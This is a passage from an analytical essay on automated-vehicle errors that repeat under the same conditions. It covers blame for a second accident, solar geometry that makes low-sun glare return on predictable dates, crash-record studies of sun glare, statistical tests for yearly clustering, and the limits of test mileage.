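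Repeatable errors are easier to repair because engineers can recreate the configuration and watch the car fail again. With System R from the opening example, whose errors are random, they would need about 10,000 attempts on average to see one miss. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and eliminate when one algorithm makes all the decisions than when many algorithms interact.

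The break-even condition assumes a complete repair. If a fraction *s* of the error remains, the total harm is *khT* before the repair and *skh*(*L* − *T*) after it, so the repeatable error does less harm only if

k[T + s(L − T)] < L

With a service life of ten years and a repair after six months, the limit on *k* is 20 if the repair removes the error completely, but about 7 if a tenth of the error remains. Waymo's first school-bus update did not end the violations in Austin, so *s* can be above zero.

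A repair may also introduce a new error. In a mailing list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that any software update may invalidate earlier experience with a vehicle. If each repair has a 50 per cent chance of creating another error that is equally harmful and slow to fix, the fleet will have two such errors on average, including the first, which halves the limit on *k*.

Random errors need not last for the whole service life either. A better camera or a larger network may reduce them after a few years, and *L* should then be the time until that happens. The condition favours repeatable errors most when engineers find them quickly and have no general way to make the system more accurate.

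### Whether the second accident is more blameworthy

An accident can reveal that another is likely. Suppose engineers think there is a 99 per cent chance that their cars behave like System R, which misses 1 encounter in 10,000 at random, and a 1 per cent chance that they behave like System S, which misses every encounter in one configuration. Both systems miss equally often, so the first miss does not change these odds. However, it raises the next car's chance of a miss in the same configuration to about 1 per cent, roughly 100 times the average rate. If that car also misses, the probability that the cars behave like System S rises from 1 to 99 per cent.

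Koopman and Widen define negligence as a failure to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. Knowledge of a first accident is part of the circumstances of the second, so an operator who knows about the first, has time to act and could avoid one road for an hour is more to blame for the second than for the first. This reasoning does not apply to two random accidents in different places, because the first gives the operator no specific precaution to take. How far it applies to Tolleson depends on what Amazon's staff knew when the second drone took off.

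Koopman and Widen argue that a good average record should not be a defence. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold computer drivers to the same standards as people and make the manufacturer responsible, though they describe current US law as "anything but clear". US regulators already consider whether an alternative design exists and how feasible it is to eliminate a risk when they decide whether that risk is unreasonable. An error with a known and avoidable trigger is therefore harder to excuse than an equally frequent error without such a trigger.

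The second accident is not always more blameworthy than the first. If ordinary testing would have exposed the error, most of the blame belongs to the decision to put the software on the road. It can also be unclear whether an accident is a repeat, because that depends on how specifically the conditions are described. "A pedestrian at dusk" would make thousands of unrelated accidents look like repeats, while a description that included every pixel would rule out repeats altogether. A sensible test is whether one could have predicted from the description that the system would make errors far more often than average. Several red-light incidents at the intersection in Joppa meet that test better than 50 spread across the country.

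If blame depended only on what a company knew, companies would also benefit from not looking for problems. Under that standard, the gaps in Tesla's data on crashes in poor visibility would make later crashes easier to excuse. A standard based on what a careful company would have known gives companies a reason to keep better records.

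## How the sun's yearly path could produce recurring accident dates

A company can more easily keep its vehicles out of a configuration that causes errors if it knows when that configuration will return. If the error depends on a low sun, it can calculate the dates from the sun's position. Nobody appears to have documented an automated vehicle that crashed on the same dates in successive years for this reason. The argument for such a pattern is based on geometry and on alignments recorded in other fields.

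### Declination, elevation and azimuth

Three angles describe where the sun is. Solar elevation is its height above the horizon. Solar azimuth is its compass direction, measured clockwise from north, with east at 90° and west at 270°. Both change from minute to minute. Solar declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead, and it changes so slowly that one value can be used for a whole day.

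*Build your own analemma* (2013), a tutorial on the lopsided figure of eight that appears when someone photographs the sun at the same clock time all year, gives the range of declination as 23.44° south to 23.44° north. Jenkins (2012), in *The Sun's position in the sky*, derives the declination δ for any date, in a form equivalent to

sin δ = sin 23.44° · sin λ

The angle λ measures the sun's progress along its yearly circuit, starting at 0° at the March equinox and growing by about one degree a day. The sine curve is steep near 0° and flat near 90°, so declination changes quickly at the equinoxes and hardly at all at the solstices. *Whither does the Sun rove?* (2011) gives the full range as roughly 47°, covered in about six months at a varying speed. Near an equinox, declination changes by one degree in two and a half days. Around the June solstice, the sun stays within one degree of its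 northern limit for about 34 days.

A second formula connects declination with the position of the sun in an observer's sky. The sky appears to turn around the celestial pole, which for an observer at latitude φ in the northern hemisphere stands due north at a height of φ. The sun is always 90° − δ away from that pole. The pole, the sun and the point directly overhead form a triangle on the sphere of the sky, and the cosine rule for such triangles gives

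sin δ = sin φ sin h + cos φ cos h cos A

with elevation h and azimuth A. The place determines everything on the right-hand side: its latitude, the direction of the road, and the height at which an obstacle appears to the camera. The date enters only through δ. Since the sun passes through every declination except the two extremes twice a year, the formula turns a place into a pair of dates.

When the sun is on the horizon, h is zero and the formula simplifies to cos A = sin δ / cos φ. Jenkins derives this version, and Anderson (2020) derives a slightly different form of it in *Derivation of Solar Position Formulae*. Anderson compared it with 304 actual sunrise directions at eight latitudes, assuming that the earth moves at constant speed in a circular orbit, and found an average error of 1.25°. That error would move the dates on the road described below by nearly three days, so date forecasts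 should use the declination from an almanac or Jenkins's corrections for the shape of the orbit.

### One road in April and August

Take a hypothetical road at 40° north, roughly the latitude of Philadelphia or Madrid, that heads 280°, slightly north of due west. As in the earlier example, a traffic signal appears 5° above the horizon when the car is 40 metres away. The sun is directly behind the signal at that moment if

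sin δ = 0.643 × 0.087 + 0.766 × 0.996 × 0.174 ≈ 0.189

This gives a declination of about 10.9° north, which the sun reaches near 18 April as it moves north and near 24 August as it moves south.

The same triangle gives the time of day. The sun moves around the pole by 15° an hour, and on these two dates it is 5° above the western horizon when it has moved 92.6° since noon. That takes about six hours and ten minutes, so the alignment occurs at about 18:10 solar time. During summer time, a clock on the central meridian of the time zone shows about 19:10. The clock time of solar noon changes slightly over the year, as *Build your own analemma* explains, but it differs by only about three minutes between these two dates.

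The error is unlikely to need exact alignment. For example, if it occurs whenever the sun is within 2° of the road's direction, the formula gives declinations from 9.3° to 12.4° when the sun is 5° high. In April the declination rises by about 0.35° a day, so it takes about nine days to cross that range, from roughly 14 to 22 April. It falls through the same range from about 20 to 28 August. A test programme that ran only from May to July would miss both of the road's date windows.

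On 18 April the sun moves north by about 9.5° an hour and sinks by about 11.3° an hour. If the error also requires the sun to be between 3° and 7° above the horizon, the alignment lasts about 20 minutes that evening. During that time, an approaching car has the sun behind or close beside the signal at some point between 67 and 29 metres from it. On the first and last days of the window, the alignment lasts about ten minutes. Shorter alignments occur for a few more days, up to about eight days from the central date.

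From 18 April to 24 August is 128 days, and from 24 August to the next 18 April is 237. An accident in April could therefore recur after about four months, on a date that people would not think of as an anniversary.

Cars heading the other way, at 100°, face a low sun in the morning. When the sun's declination is 4.4° south, near 9 March and 4 October, it is straight ahead of them and 5° high at about 06:40 solar time. US clocks go forward on the second Sunday in March, which in 2026 was the 8th, in the middle of the first window. On a time zone's central meridian, the alignment moved overnight from about 06:50 to about 07:50 clock time. A delivery van starting its round at 07:30 would have encountered it only after the change.

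### Short windows and long ones

Near an equinox, the direction of the low sun shifts by about half a degree a day, while near a solstice it barely moves. Roads at the same latitude therefore have windows of very different lengths. The table keeps the sun at 5° and the tolerance at 2°:

| Road heading | Dates with the sun straight ahead | Date windows |
|---|---|---|
| 265.8° | 20 March and 23 September | Two, of about 8 days each |
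| 280° | 18 April and 24 August | Two, of about 9 days each |
| 294.6° | 31 May and 12 July | One, of about 60 days |
| 296.6° | 21 June | One, of about 42 days |
| More than 298.6° | None | None |

At this latitude and elevation, the sun never gets further north than an azimuth of 296.6°. On the road heading 294.6°, the sun moves across the whole 4° range and back, so the spring and summer windows merge into one. The road heading 296.6° has a shorter window because the sun covers only half of that range.

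How closely the sun must line up with the road matters as much as the road's heading. If the sun only has to be within 10° of the road's direction, which may be enough for lens flare, the 280° road has two windows of about 46 days each, and its accidents would follow the seasons rather than particular dates. Accidents that cluster on nearly fixed dates in spring or autumn would suggest an error that occurs only when the sun is in a precise position, such as directly behind a signal or in a narrow gap between buildings.

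Leap years hardly disturb the pattern. The sun takes about 365.24 days to return to the same declination, so after a 365-day year it gets there about a quarter of a day late. After three such years the delay is about three quarters of a day, and then 29 February cancels most of it. A window therefore moves by a day at most during a vehicle's working life. On the 280° road, a quarter of a day changes the sun's direction by about 0.1°, which is small compared with a tolerance of 2°.

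The air bends the light of a low sun and makes the sun look higher than it is. According to a formula that Jenkins cites, the shift is about 0.16° when the sun is 5° above the horizon, which moves the dates by less than half a day.

### What else has to recur

The sun returns every year, but an accident recurs only if several other things hold as well:

- The obstacle is there again. A traffic signal probably will be, while a crane like the one in Tolleson will have gone.
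- The sky is clear.
- A vehicle of the fleet passes during those 20 minutes.
- The software still has the weakness.
- Nobody acted on the first accident by repairing the software, moving the obstacle or closing the road to the fleet.

Even then, the vehicle has to miss the obstacle, and no driver or other safeguard may prevent the collision.

The chance that all of this happens is a product of probabilities, some for conditions that apply to a whole window and others for conditions that apply to a single day. As an example with invented figures, suppose the obstacle is still there with probability 0.5, the software still has the weakness with probability 0.4, and nobody has acted with probability 0.5. Each of these three conditions holds for the whole window or not at all, and the product of their probabilities is 0.1. Suppose also that on any one evening the sky is clear with probability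 0.5, a vehicle passes in time with probability 0.2, and the encounter ends in a collision with probability 0.5. The product for each evening is 0.05.

| Where a second accident could fall | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on 18 April of the next year | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| On any of the nine days in April | 0.1 × (1 − 0.95⁹) | 3.7%, or 1 in 27 |
| On any of the 18 days in both windows | 0.1 × (1 − 0.95¹⁸) | 6.0%, or 1 in 17 |

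A second accident within the April window is about seven times as likely as one on the exact date. A longer window would raise the probability, but never above 10 per cent, the chance that the obstacle and the weakness are both still there and nobody has intervened. The table also assumes that each evening's weather is independent of the last. If the nine evenings were always all clear or all cloudy, the chance for the April window would fall from 3.7 to 3.1 per cent.

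With these figures, an accident is unlikely to recur on a single road. But a fleet that had caused one accident at each of 1,000 such places would have about 37 repeats in the April-type window of the following year, and five on the exact date. Repeats over several years would be much rarer, because each further accident gives the operator another reason to act and most fleets change their software many times in that period.

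Matching dates are weak evidence by themselves. If two accidents at the same place are unrelated, the second still has about a 1 in 41 chance of falling within four days of the first one's anniversary. Investigators learn more from the sun's position. The sun was 5° high and straight ahead in two crashes on the 280° road, although one happened on 18 April and the other on 24 August.

A fleet's accidents may show no yearly peak even if every one of its errors depends on the sun, because roads point in all directions and each road has its own accident dates. A common date appears only where many roads share a heading, as in a city with a street grid.

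### Manhattan's sunsets

Manhattan's grid is the best-documented example. Its cross streets point about 29° north of west, and on two dates a year the sun sets in line with them, which New Yorkers call Manhattanhenge. Jenkins calculated these dates as 28 May and 14 July for 2013. The American Museum of Natural History's *Manhattanhenge* uses an azimuth of 299.1° and a sun just above the horizon. For 2026 it lists 28 May and 12 July, when half the sun's disc was visible, and 29 May and 11 July, when the whole disc was. Since 2016, the first of these dates has always been 28 or 29 May, which is consistent with the small shift caused by leap years.

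The height of the horizon has a larger effect. *The second Manhattanhenge of 2026 occurs this week* (2026), a Space.com article, explains that the calculation places the sun a degree or slightly less above the true horizon, to allow for hills and landmarks in New Jersey. So close to the solstice, one degree of elevation moves the date by four or five days, compared with about two days on the 280° road in April. A forecast for a real junction would therefore need the height of the skyline as well as the direction of the road. The skyline can also hide an alignment that the formula predicts. According to the museum's page, the winter sunrise counterpart is hidden from many places because the ground rises towards the east.

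A car would have trouble on many more evenings than the four official dates. At the summer solstice the sun sets about 32° north of west, according to 6sqft's *AMNH to celebrate Manhattanhenge with free block party this weekend*. That is farther north than the streets point, so the sun lines up with them shortly before it sets, when by the formula it is no more than about 2.6° high. The museum says the low sun appears between the buildings throughout the period from 28 May to 12 July. A westbound car on 42nd Street could have the sun straight ahead on every clear evening for 46 days.

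Faherty, the museum astrophysicist who calculates the dates, also recommends the evenings just outside that period, because the sun then sets nearly in line with the grid. With a tolerance of 2°, the window would run from about 21 May to 22 July. During those two months, a weakness to low sun could affect thousands of trips on dozens of parallel streets. The museum points out that if the grid ran exactly north–south and east–west, the alignments would come at the equinoxes. The windows would then last only about a week each.

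The museum's page also says that in other places, glare blinds drivers and traffic stalls when the sun lines up with a stretch of road. It gives no figures, and Manhattanhenge shows that the alignment recurs without showing that accidents recur with it.

### Satellite dishes and a missile alarm

Sun outages come closer to a recurring failure. A geostationary satellite circles above the equator once a day, so it stays at a fixed point in the sky, where ground stations point their dishes. Twice a year, for several days in a row, the sun passes directly behind the satellite, and its microwave noise drowns out the satellite's signal for several minutes each day.

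The satellite's position determines the dates. Seen from 40° north, a satellite due south appears about 6.3° below the celestial equator, the line in the sky above the earth's equator. The sun is equally far below that line near 4 March and 9 October. Both dates are close to an equinox, when the sun's position shifts north or south quickly, so the window is short.

A satellite sun outage repeats more reliably than a camera error on a road. The satellite stays in position, the dish stays pointed at it, and clouds have little effect on microwaves. Nearly every condition for an outage is almost certain to be met, and a station operator can calculate the times years in advance. The sun's position relative to the road is equally predictable, but a camera error also depends on weather and traffic, which are harder to predict.

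Geometry probably also contributed to the Soviet false missile alarm of 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the warning centre, took no action because he thought nobody would start a war with just five missiles.

The designers had tried to protect the system from sunlight by having its satellites view American missile fields at a grazing angle from high above northern Europe. From there, a rising missile would stand out against black space, and a long stretch of air would absorb much of the sunlight reflected from clouds. According to the reconstruction in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellite Cosmos 1382, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line at the moment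 of the alarm. The same grazing angle could have let high clouds above the base act as mirrors and send a concentrated reflection to the satellite, with little air in the way to weaken it.

They describe the role of the clouds as a guess. A press report in the National Security Archive gives this some support. It cites the *Washington Post* on an investigation that traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from cloud tops, which confirms the reflection but not the exact alignment.

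The alarm came three days after the equinox, but it is not documented as recurring every year. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that it may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational the year before. The sun's return to the same declination would not have been enough to repeat the alarm, because a satellite also had to be at the right point in its orbit and clouds had to be over the right place. On the 280° road, by contrast, clouds prevent the error.

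According to Forden and colleagues, engineers also modified the system's hardware and software to filter out such events. From 1984 the Soviet Union apparently kept another satellite over the eastern Atlantic, so that at least one of two very different views would be free of reflections. Forden and colleagues think the need to watch the oceans for submarine-launched missiles was perhaps a more important reason for the later satellites of this kind than avoiding false alarms.

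The second view works because the sun cannot line up with the missile fields and both satellites at once. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, different inputs are difficult for the two views. A second forward-facing camera on a car adds little protection of this kind, but a roadside camera facing the other way could help.

### Yearly causes other than the sun

Accidents can recur at the same time of year for reasons other than the sun's position. Leaves hide signs and signals from spring to autumn, at any time of day and in any weather. Snow covers lane markings in winter. More buses and children are at the roadside during school terms, so an error like the one Waymo's cars made with stopped school buses in Austin has few chances to occur in the summer holidays. On Saturdays in August, New York closes Park Avenue and several other streets to cars, so similar barriers and diversions return every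 year.

The timing of failures helps separate these causes. If the sun is responsible, failures should occur within minutes of the same solar time, on clear days, and in a second window on the other side of the solstice. Failures caused by foliage should last for months and start earlier after a warm spring. School terms usually begin on a particular weekday, so their dates can shift by several days from year to year, while the sun's shift by one at most. An engineer who suspects the sun after an April crash on the 280° road can check in August instead of waiting a year.

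That check can mislead, however, because other parts of the configuration may also change with the season. On 24 August the sun is where it was on 18 April, but trees that were almost bare in April are in full leaf. The leaves may shade the camera and prevent the error, or break the sunlight into patches and make it worse.

A failure may also require two yearly conditions to coincide. In early October, eastbound cars on the same road face the low sun at about 07:30, when school buses are collecting children. If the software fails only when a stopped bus is in front of the sun, an engineer who drives the road at the right minute on a clear Sunday will not see the failure, because no school buses are running.

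## What accident records show about season and light

Accident records can test three claims that are easily confused. The weakest is that accidents are more common when drivers face the sun. A stronger claim is that they are more common at certain places in certain seasons, as we would expect on a road that lines up with the low sun in April and August. The strongest is that they recur on the same dates each year. For human drivers, there is good evidence that facing the sun contributes to accidents and some evidence of seasonal effects. There is no known documented case of an autonomous fleet having accidents on the same date each year.

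### Drivers facing the sun

The most precise figures come from Chiba, a Japanese prefecture next to Tokyo, where police record the coordinates of injury accidents and the vehicles' direction of travel. Hagita and Mori used these records in *The Effect of Sun Glare on Traffic Accidents in Chiba Prefecture, Japan* to calculate where the sun was relative to the vehicle most responsible for each accident. Of 134,339 accidents from 2007 to 2011, they analysed 57,814 that happened in daylight and fine weather.

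In fine weather, accidents were most common when the sun was in front of the vehicle. Roads run in all directions, so if sunlight made no difference, accidents would be about equally common at every angle between the vehicle's heading and the sun. At night and in bad weather, the angle made almost no difference. The 31,024 daytime accidents in bad weather are the best control, because people drive to work on the same roads at the same hours whether or not the sun is out. Commuting patterns alone would therefore have produced the same result in bad weather.

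In 10,352 of the fine-weather accidents, the sun was within 45 degrees of the direction of travel. The totals in Hagita and Mori's seasonal analysis imply that it was within 45 degrees of straight behind in another 9,141. There were therefore about 13 per cent more accidents with the sun ahead, a difference of some 1,200, or about 2 per cent of all accidents in fine daylight. The effect of glare is probably larger at small angles, because a limit of 45 degrees includes many drivers whom the sun didn't bother. Accidents were also slightly more common with the sun behind, perhaps because sunlight reflected from mirrors and from the rear window of the car in front, so this is not a neutral comparison.

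Pedestrians and cyclists were most affected. The odds that the sun was ahead rather than behind were about 1.85 times as high in accidents involving a pedestrian as in accidents involving only cars, and about 1.8 times as high in accidents involving a cyclist. The vehicle's speed made no clear difference.

When the sun was ahead of the driver, the accident rate was highest with the sun about 10 to 40 degrees above the horizon, and it fell when the sun was lower. Hagita and Mori explain in a later paper, *Traffic Accident Analysis of Sun Glare and Twilight* (2015), that terrain often hides the sun shortly before sunset. The accident rate was lower than usual then, but shortly after sunset it was higher than at any other time. An accident record marked only "dusk" therefore does not show whether the driver had the sun in their eyes or was driving in fading light.

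Mitra's research in Tucson, Arizona, used a simpler method. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Driving blind* (2020), it covered three years of crash reports from signalised intersections on east–west commuter roads and found more collisions in the direction of travel most exposed to glare. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, reports that low sun was associated with more rear-end and side-impact collisions but had no effect on their severity. Hagita and Mori criticise a 2008 version of Mitra's analysis for sorting roads into only four compass directions, treating the full hours after sunrise and before sunset as glare periods, and ignoring the weather. Ignoring the weather matters less in Tucson, which has more than 300 sunny days a year.

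SWOV also cites a 30 per cent increase in crashes in Edmonton, Canada, and a 20 per cent increase during the morning rush hour in the Netherlands. These figures are not directly comparable with the 13 per cent from Chiba, which includes many accidents with the sun fairly high or well to one side.

### Seasons and places

In Tucson, glare was worst in early spring and autumn, as expected for east–west roads, which line up with the low sun near the equinoxes. In Chiba, where the roads in the study ran in all directions, the season made much less difference. The odds that the sun was ahead rather than behind were about 12 per cent higher in winter accidents than in summer ones. Roads with different headings line up with the low sun on different dates, so combining them hides most of the seasonal pattern.

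Commuting hours can also create a seasonal peak in accidents, even if glare is equally dangerous all year. SWOV reports that low sun has the greatest effect in autumn, winter and spring. In the Netherlands, the midsummer sun has been up for hours by the morning rush hour, so fewer commuters face it near the horizon.

None of this shows that a particular junction has more accidents in the same weeks every year. In an earlier study of pedestrian accidents, Hagita and Mori found no spots where glare had raised the accident rate. A fleet could still have such spots, because cars running the same software are more likely than human drivers to fail in the same place. Injury accidents are also so rare at any one junction that a local effect would be hard to detect.

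Predicting the season when sun glare will affect a particular junction requires knowing the skyline as well as the direction of the road. Li and colleagues (2019) obtained both from Google Street View panoramas. They used a neural network to separate the sky from buildings and trees, then used the sun's path to calculate when the sun would be unobstructed and close to the driver's line of sight. They tried the method in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It predicts glare rather than accidents, and a panorama taken in July could make a street look shadier than it is in March, when the trees are bare.

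### Automated vehicles at dawn and dusk

The evidence about automated vehicles that looks strongest concerns dawn and dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, report that automated vehicles had accidents 5.25 times as often as human drivers in those conditions (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 10.8). They matched each of 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California with five crashes of human drivers at the same or a similar location, controlling for day of the week and time of day. They then used a statistical model to estimate which features were more typical of the automated vehicles' crashes.

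The comparison includes only crashes, so it can't show how often either group crashes per mile at dusk. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, five at dusk, and automated cars have 20 over the same distance, four at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 4 to 16 for the automated cars and 5 to 95 for the human drivers. The odds ratio is therefore 4.75, even though the automated cars had fewer crashes at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that the two groups differ too much in exposure, meaning how much and where they drive, to compare their accidents directly.

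The raw figures show the opposite. In the supplement to their paper, Abdel-Aty and Ding report that 2.6 per cent of crashes for the 548 automated vehicles (about 14 crashes) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9 per cent for human drivers. These shares give an odds ratio of about 0.5, so matching and statistical adjustment raised it tenfold. If matching alone had this effect, only about 14 of the 2,740 matched human crashes happened at dawn or dusk, a tenth of the 4.9 per cent share. The supplement does not give the actual number.

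Matching by time of day also removes much of the difference the model is supposed to measure. Two crashes on the same road at 18:00 differ in light mainly because they happened at different times of year. The model also adjusts for injury severity, which is a result of the crash. The supplement contains arithmetic errors as well. It lists about 0.05 accidents per million miles for human drivers, but its own totals work out to about 0.5. This error does not affect the odds ratio.

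Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that shadows, reflections and rapidly changing light interfere with the vehicles' sensors. This is plausible, but crash reports alone cannot confirm it, and much of dawn and dusk has no direct sunlight. The result doesn't measure glare, but it is a reason to study low light further.

Later work makes the figure less alarming but doesn't settle the question. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared crashes per mile and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did in the same areas. If both groups drive the same share of their miles at dawn and dusk, Waymo's crash rate at those times would exceed the human rate only if more than 15 per cent of its crashes happened then, over three times the human share of 4.9 per cent. The share in the earlier sample was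 only 2.6 per cent, although that sample covers other companies and includes more minor collisions.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) discusses the 5.25 figure but does not reconcile it with newer data or report a separate result for dawn and dusk. Jang's findings on turning show how much such comparisons depend on definitions. Abdel-Aty and Ding found turning nearly twice as likely in crashes of automated vehicles as in crashes of human-driven ones. In Jang's data, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Jang warns that the two results are not directly comparable.

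### Testing for recurring dates

None of these studies looked for accidents that recur on the same dates, and the published investigations of Tolleson, Joppa, Phoenix and Austin do not report any. NHTSA has not released the dates of the incidents in Joppa, where a test for recurrence would be most useful. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence against such a pattern, because few places have had enough driverless traffic for long enough to produce one over several years. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo drove only 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022, compared with 13.5 million in 2024.

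A standard test for a yearly pattern is the Rayleigh test. It treats the year as a circle, so that 31 December and 1 January are neighbours. Day *d* of the year becomes the angle θ = 360° · d/365, and each accident becomes an arrow of length 1 pointing in that direction. The length of the average arrow is the mean resultant length:

R = √[(average of cos θ)² + (average of sin θ)²]

R is 1 if all accidents fall on one date and close to 0 if they are spread evenly over the year. For *n* accidents, the probability of getting at least this value of R by chance is roughly

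p ≈ e^(−nR²)

For example, nine accidents with an R of 0.6 give nR² = 3.24 and a p of about 0.04. If accidents were equally likely on every day of the year, nine dates would cluster this strongly about four times in 100. That is weak evidence if someone picked the junction from a long list, because a search of 1,000 junctions with nine unrelated accidents each would produce about 40 such results by chance. The accidents also have to be independent, so the two drones that hit the crane in Tolleson on the same morning should count as one event.

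The Rayleigh test can miss exactly the pattern that the sun would produce. Arrows that point in different directions partly cancel, and most roads that line up with the low sun do so on two dates a year. The table shows the result for ten hypothetical accidents. Doubling every angle before averaging makes dates half a year apart coincide:

| Dates of the accidents | R | p | R with doubled angles | p with doubled angles |
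|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on 18 April | 1 | below 0.0001 | 1 | below 0.0001 |
| Five on 18 April, five on 24 August | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Five on 20 March, five on 23 September | 0.04 | 0.99 | almost 1 | below 0.0001 |

On the road that heads 280°, all ten accidents could fall on the two predicted dates without producing a significant result. The average arrow would point to 21 June, a date with no accidents. Doubling the angles works well for dates near the equinoxes but fails for dates three months apart, because the doubled arrows point in opposite directions.

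It is better to predict the date windows before counting accidents. After a first accident on 18 April, the windows for the 280° road cover 18 days of the year. If accidents were equally likely on every day, the chance that at least three of the next five accidents would fall in those windows is about 1 in 900.

### Why the sun's angle is a better variable than the date

Few junctions will ever have five accidents involving the same fleet, but accidents from different places can be combined using the angle between the sun and the direction of travel. A crash on an eastbound road in March and one on a northwestbound road in June count as the same kind of event if both cars had the sun 5 degrees high and straight ahead.

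Suppose that a fleet drives 2 per cent of its daytime miles with a low sun almost straight ahead, and that 6 of its 20 daytime accidents happen under those conditions. If the low sun had no effect on accident risk, the expected number would be 0.4, and the probability of six or more would be about two in a million. The 20 accidents could all have happened at different junctions and on dates spread across the year, in which case a test of the dates alone would find no pattern.

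The angle also helps to separate the sun from other seasonal causes. Leaves, school terms and winter darkness affect a road in both directions, while glare mainly affects vehicles facing the sun. An analyst can compare accidents in opposite directions at the same hour, then check whether the difference disappears on cloudy days. As in Chiba, this doesn't require the fleet's total mileage, but the analyst still needs the cloudy-day check if the fleet mostly drives west in the evening.

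The method needs precise records. Rounding a crash time to the nearest quarter of an hour can shift the sun's calculated position by nearly 2 degrees, as much as the tolerance on the 280° road. Weather records are often even less precise. In Chiba, "fine" included skies with almost 80 per cent cloud cover, so some accidents in the sunny group happened when the sun was hidden. This would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

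### Gaps in US crash reports

Police can ask a human driver about glare, and some record the answer. *Headlight glare in police-reported crash data* (Brumbelow, 2026) studied glare reports from 11 US states. A driverless car has no driver to ask, so someone has to calculate the sun's position or examine the camera images. NHTSA requested the coordinates, date and time of each crash in its visibility investigation. Its Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but the public files give only the month and year of each incident, which is not precise enough to place a crash within a nine-day window.

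Companies also do not have to report how far their vehicles drive or whether a person was driving, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its study by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but comparing it with human driving is still a problem because federal mileage figures for human drivers are not broken down by time of day. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) says incident reports are useful for spotting safety problems, but studies that account for exposure are stronger evidence for comparisons.

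Unless accident counts are adjusted for mileage, a fleet's growth alone can look like a seasonal pattern. Suppose a fleet's mileage grows at a steady rate, tripling every year, and its accidents grow in proportion. More accidents then happen late in each year than early, which gives an R of about 0.17 even though the season has no effect. With 100 accidents, p is about 0.05, and the false peak falls in October. A company can avoid this mistake by repeatedly drawing random sets of trips from its own logs and counting how often their dates cluster as strongly as the accidents do.

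Changes in reporting rules can also create a false pattern. On 16 June 2025, NHTSA raised its reporting threshold from any physical contact to a level closer to that for police reports. Anyone who combines months from before and after that date may mistake the resulting drop in reports for a seasonal drop in accidents.

Duplicate reports are even more misleading in a search for matching dates. Companies file updated reports, and two companies may report the same crash. Jang began with 3,773 filings, removed 437 by keeping only the latest version of each report, and later removed another 363 by merging reports of the same crash. If the nine accidents in the Rayleigh example each appeared twice, R would still be 0.6, but p would fall from about 0.04 to 0.0015.

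Company reports also omit relevant facts. Jang used a language model to classify the written descriptions and checked its answers against the separate data fields. For lighting, this check was possible for only about 40 per cent of incidents, and the model was right in 86 per cent of those. Because only a few per cent of crashes happen at dawn or dusk, an error rate of 14 per cent could easily hide a real difference or create a false one. The lighting field is a better source where companies have filled it in.

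Software changes are harder to deal with. An analyst who combines several years of crashes may mix a version that had the weakness with others that did not, but examining each version separately leaves very few accidents. If a company updates its software every six weeks, its cars receive three new versions between an April crash on the 280° road and the August window. A lack of crashes in August could then mean that an update had removed the weakness without anyone noticing.

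## Why test mileage can miss a repeatable error

Before release, a fleet has few or no accidents to analyse, so companies drive test cars and count failures. Even if no car fails during testing, the failure rate may still be above zero, and the rule of three gives the highest plausible rate.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in every encounter, independently of the others. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is 5 per cent when np is about 3. If p were any higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be below 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon with 300 operations and no disaster, for example,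 can claim only that the risk is below about 1 per cent.

The rule works equally well for repeatable errors if the tester picks encounters at random from all those the fleet will have in service. After 30,000 such encounters, System R and System S from the opening example each have a 5 per cent chance of having made no errors. But test drives are rarely a random sample.

### The 275 million miles

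*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, contains the best-known calculation of how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so by the rule of three the vehicles would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

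Kalra and Paddock call this a lower bound because it assumes that the cars cause no deaths during the test. If the cars cause 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. For example, 1.6 million miles without a crash are enough to show that the cars crash no more often than human drivers, who have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

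The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, that miles are independent, and that the vehicle does not change. Koopman warns that each software update may invalidate the earlier miles. If so, a company that updates every six weeks would have to drive all 275 million miles between updates, which would take nearly 11,000 cars at RAND's pace.

The test miles also have to resemble the miles in service. In a mailing list discussion of the RAND figures, one engineer calculated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show a crash rate at least as good as human drivers'. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this was true only if the cars drove "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

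### Repeated routes and hours

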